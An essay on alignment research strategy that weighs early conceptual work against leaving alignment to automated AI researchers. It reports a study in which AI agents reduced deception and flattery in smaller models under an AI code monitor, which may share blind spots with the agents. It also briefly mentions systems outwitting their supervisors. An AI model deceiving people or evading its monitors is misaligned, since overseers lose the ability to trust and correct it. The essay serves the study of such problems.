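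Some conceptual work done before the tests has proved useful to experimenters. Carlsmith counts the 2018 proposal for debate between AI systems and a 2019 analysis of learned goals as conceptual research. Researchers tested debate on capable language models about six years after the proposal. If the theorists had waited, the experimenters would have had to think of debate themselves. They might have done so quickly, so it is unclear how much time the early work saved.

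The tests may also come too late for anyone to learn much from them. Airlines get clear feedback from crashes, and passengers have strong reasons to demand safety. Even so, Barak points out that it took 50 years for the fatality rate per passenger-kilometre to fall roughly a hundredfold. AI developers may have much less time, and they cannot measure success by a single outcome such as a safe landing.

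*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains when people can leave a problem for AI to solve later. It considers a period when AI speeds up research so much that a century of progress takes a decade. Searching for drug candidates by hand achieves little if AI will soon do it much faster. But delay is a mistake if the problem arrives before AI can help, or if an opportunity to prevent it disappears first. Treaties, institutions and training also take years, and better AI might not speed them up much.

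They wrote mainly about problems other than alignment, such as how to govern the use of outer space. Their argument also applies to alignment, except that alignment researchers who postpone their work have to rely on help from weaker AI systems. A superhuman system that pursues what people want could help with space law, but researchers can't use one to discover how to build the first one.

### When AI systems do the research

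If AI systems can soon do alignment research cheaply, people who wait will get far more research for the same money. Carlsmith acknowledges that some people may waste time automating safety research just before a more capable model makes that much easier. But developers can also use AI to build more capable AI, which leaves less time before dangerous systems arrive.

The best evidence on what AI systems can already do as researchers comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests, in other models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

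Each run began with a literature search. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It could also see what the other agents had tried. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a separate AI monitor checked their code.

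For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gets 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. They also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

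The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviours. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better in almost every comparison.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal every time, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

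The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could repeatedly revise their proposals after seeing the results, while the human researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, so luck in the scoring probably raised it. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to treat the comparison as a direct contest. Five agents, at about $4 an hour each, cost less than $1,000 for 48 hours, excluding the computing for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

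The study meets the condition on control unusually well, because the agents could not see the final benchmark and had to describe each method before learning its score. Its evidence on transfer is much weaker, since a model with 30 billion parameters is far from superhuman. The monitors also ran on the same model as the agents, so they may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

Chen and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because public benchmarks already measured them. They contrast these behaviours with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to report what it knows. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. Someone had to choose several good measures first, and the agents could not have learned from their scores whether those were the right ones.

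Anthropic had also reported progress on a problem closer to supervising superhuman systems. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company studied whether language models could help align their own successors. Its agents looked for better methods of weak-to-strong training and, according to Anthropic, outperformed human researchers. The experimenters could calculate a score in this case too.

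These results make premise 5 look like worse advice for human researchers. Following it would move them from conceptual research to work with clear scores, which AI systems are learning to do fastest. Human researchers may add more by deciding which failures matter and how to measure them. That requires arguments about systems that do not exist yet, as well as experiments to check whether a proposed measure works.

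AI systems may become good at conceptual research too. Carlsmith already finds them helpful in philosophy, and they could produce more arguments without waiting for slow experiments. But people might struggle to tell which arguments were good. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train an AI on. Careful conceptual research now would provide some of those examples and make later automation easier.

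### Whether an AI scientist will solve the problem

Barak wants AI systems to help with safety research, but he doubts a plan in which developers first build an expert AI researcher, then have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI. He expects AI abilities to improve unevenly and many companies to release systems as they go. By the time an AI is better than people at all of safety research, other AI systems will already be doing work in which mistakes could cause great harm, so developers could not wait for that AI to solve alignment first.

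He also doubts that there is a single insight for an AI scientist to find. He compares safety to computer security, which depends on many layers of protection. A new method of finding software flaws would help little if companies could not send out secure updates. Similarly, developers need to collect data, build tests and set up monitoring now if they want to use later discoveries. He would devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety at all times, instead of relying on a burst of research at the end.

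An advocate of automation can accept much of this. Carlsmith does not assume that people will stop supervising the AI researchers, and he thinks developers may have to slow down to leave enough time for the work. The sharper disagreement is over how much useful research could be done in the period before dangerous systems are widespread. If Barak is right that there will be no clear gap, leaving most of the work until then is very risky.

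Barak is just as sceptical of research that shows no sign of working on current models. He expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he thinks a method that will work later should usually show some promise now. This is a good reason to ask theorists for early results, as Dewey did with MIRI, but a weaker reason to reject research on failures that appear only when a system can outwit its supervisors, because a method for preventing those failures might have nothing to fix in a current model.
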